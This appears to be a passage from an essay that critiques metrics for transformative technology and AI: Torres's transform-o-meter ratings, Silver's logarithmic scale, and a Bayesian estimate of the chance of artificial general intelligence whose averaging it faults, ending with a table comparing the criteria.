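| Criterion | Wheel | World Wide Web | Communism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has replaced it | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Economic impact | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| One person or group created it quickly | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Its full impact came quickly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Novelty | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody else was likely to invent it | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Score from the formula | 60 | 70 | 63 |
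| Score that Torres gives | 60 | 90 | 63 |

The wheel scores 18 out of 30, which converts to 60, three points below communism. The Web's stated score of 90 is a mistake, because its ratings give 70. Torres also gives the Web the lowest rating for speed while noting that its impact came within ten years, which should earn a 5. Correcting that rating would raise the score from 70 to 83.

The larger problem is that only one of the six criteria measures how much the invention changed the world. The wheel loses points because several societies invented it independently. If one person had invented it in a single workshop and nobody else could have, it would score 87, though its effect on transport would be the same. Torres acknowledges that the ratings are largely discretionary and agrees with critics that the speed of an impact seems irrelevant to how transformative it was. He kept the speed criterion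 because it might help identify urgent developments in AI.

The forecaster Nate Silver has proposed a scale modelled on the one for earthquakes, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Each step up represents a tenfold increase in power, and inventions of magnitude 6 are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 7. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* places farming, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb below 10, a level that only the emergence of human beings has reached. A logarithmic scale suits changes that differ so much in size, but Silver's has no measured quantity that grows tenfold with each step, as ground movement does on the earthquake scale.

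Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, offer what they call a formal metric. They list nine abilities that they associate with general intelligence, such as learning, creativity and setting goals. They then use seven achievements in AI, including victories at chess, Go and poker, to update the probability of each ability with Bayes' rule:

P(*h*|*e*) = P(*e*|*h*)P(*h*) / [P(*e*|*h*)P(*h*) + P(*e*|not *h*)P(not *h*)]

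Here *h* is the hypothesis and *e* is the new evidence. For the ability to combine simple skills into higher intelligence, the probability stood at 0.75 before they considered AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Their next figure is what the rule gives if AlphaGo's success had a probability of 0.8 when the hypothesis was true and 0.2 when it was false:

(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.923

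Bayes' rule is sound, but the authors chose the probabilities that went into it. They started every ability at 0.5 and left two at that value because they had no relevant evidence. They then averaged the nine final probabilities to get 0.834 and concluded there was an 83 percent chance of artificial general intelligence.

Averaging these figures is wrong if general intelligence requires all nine abilities. The chance of having all nine can't be higher than the chance of having the least likely one, which is 50 percent. If the abilities were independent, the chance of having all nine would be about 14 percent. Even a correct calculation would estimate only whether such an AI is possible. A machine with a probability of 83 percent could transform human life or be used by hardly anyone.

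### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What it measures | Threshold | When people can apply it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, by comparison with history | Effects on civilisation | At least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | In hindsight, or earlier as a forecast | Which measure decides the comparison |
| Transformative AI, by jobs or wages | What AI can do at the cost of human workers | Tasks behind most jobs in 2016, or over half of wages | As soon as the AI exists | Whether anyone uses it |
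| Three levels of transformation | Irreversibility, breadth and extremity | A different one for each level | In advance as potential, later as fact | A minimum size for the lowest level |
| General-purpose technology | Range of uses, improvement and spillovers | No number | After it has spread | How large the effects are |
| Perez's technological revolution | Linked changes in inputs, infrastructure, industry and habits | All the elements together | While the cluster is forming, though scholars may disagree | Which revolutions were larger |
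| Output growth | Total production | 30 percent a year | During the change | Free services, unpaid work and who gains |
| Productivity growth | Output from given labour and capital | 3 to 5 times the historical average | During the change, after several years of data | Unrecorded investment and better quality |
| Break in economic regularities | Growth per person and labour's share of income | No number | During the change, once a break is clear | Changes outside the economy |
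| Compressed progress | Amount and speed of technical progress | A century in a decade | Afterwards, ideally against a list made in advance | A way to count progress |
| Transform-o-meter | Six ratings of an invention | None | At any time, by judgement | Size, in five of the six ratings |
| Formal metric for the singularity | Chance of artificial general intelligence | None | At any time, by judgement | The size of the change |
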